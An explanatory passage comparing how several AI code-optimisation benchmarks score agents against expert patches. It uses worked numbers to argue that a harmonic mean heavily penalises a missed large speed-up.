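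A ratio of 1 means the agent's code runs as fast as the expert's. *Accelerate Bench* reports that SWE-fficiency combines the ratios with a harmonic mean. This lowers an agent's score most when it misses a large improvement that the expert found. Suppose the expert makes three programs twice as fast and a fourth 20 times as fast. If the agent leaves the fourth unchanged, its ratio there is 0.05.

| Summary of the four ratios | Agent equals the expert on the other three | Agent is twice as fast as the expert on the other three |
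|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.76 | 1.51 |
| Median | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Geometric mean | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.17 | 0.19 |

One missed improvement reduces the harmonic mean by 83%, and beating the expert everywhere else barely raises it. The harmonic mean also reflects total running time, as Smith wanted. If the expert's four programs take one second each, the first agent's take 23 seconds in total, so its harmonic mean is 4/23, or 0.17. ARC-AGI-3's capped squares would give the same agent 75%.

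The choice matters because models tend to fail in this way. *SWE-fficiency* found that they do well on easier problems but struggle when the program runs for a long time or the expert achieved a large speed-up. They often change the wrong function, or stop at a modest gain before they match the expert. The paper uses geometric means to describe groups of results, such as the typical expert speed-up, where there is no reason to penalise low values.

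A harmonic mean can be used here because the ratios never reach zero. Code that an agent leaves unchanged still runs, at a speed-up of 1. *PerfAgent* gives an expert speed-up of 3.57 for its 100 tasks, so an agent that changes nothing gets a ratio of 1/3.57, or about 0.28. An unsolved ARC-AGI-3 level has no such minimum above zero.

With the harmonic mean, unlike the geometric mean, the baseline does not cancel when agents are compared, so a better or worse expert patch can change which agent ranks first.

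Benchmarks with very similar data use other scoring rules. *Accelerate Bench* describes GSO's headline result as success in reaching a speed target set by the expert's solution, so an agent gets no extra credit for exceeding the target. SWE-Perf measures how much an agent reduces the original program's running time and uses the expert's patch only as a reference point. *SWE-Opt* (2026) counts a change only if it exceeds the variation between repeated runs, and tests several workloads per task, whereas SWE-fficiency uses one.

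Accelerate Bench averages the share of running time that each agent saves, so it ranks agents in the same order as a harmonic mean of their speed-ups would. If an agent saves nothing on one program and 90% on another, its speed-ups are 1 and 10 and its average saving is 45%. That saving is equivalent to a speed-up of 1 / (1 − 0.45) = 1.82, which is the harmonic mean of 1 and 10. Their geometric mean is 3.16. All of these benchmarks start from the running times of AI-written code, so their different rules reflect what each group of designers wanted to reward. Counting how many chose a harmonic mean would not show that it is the better summary.
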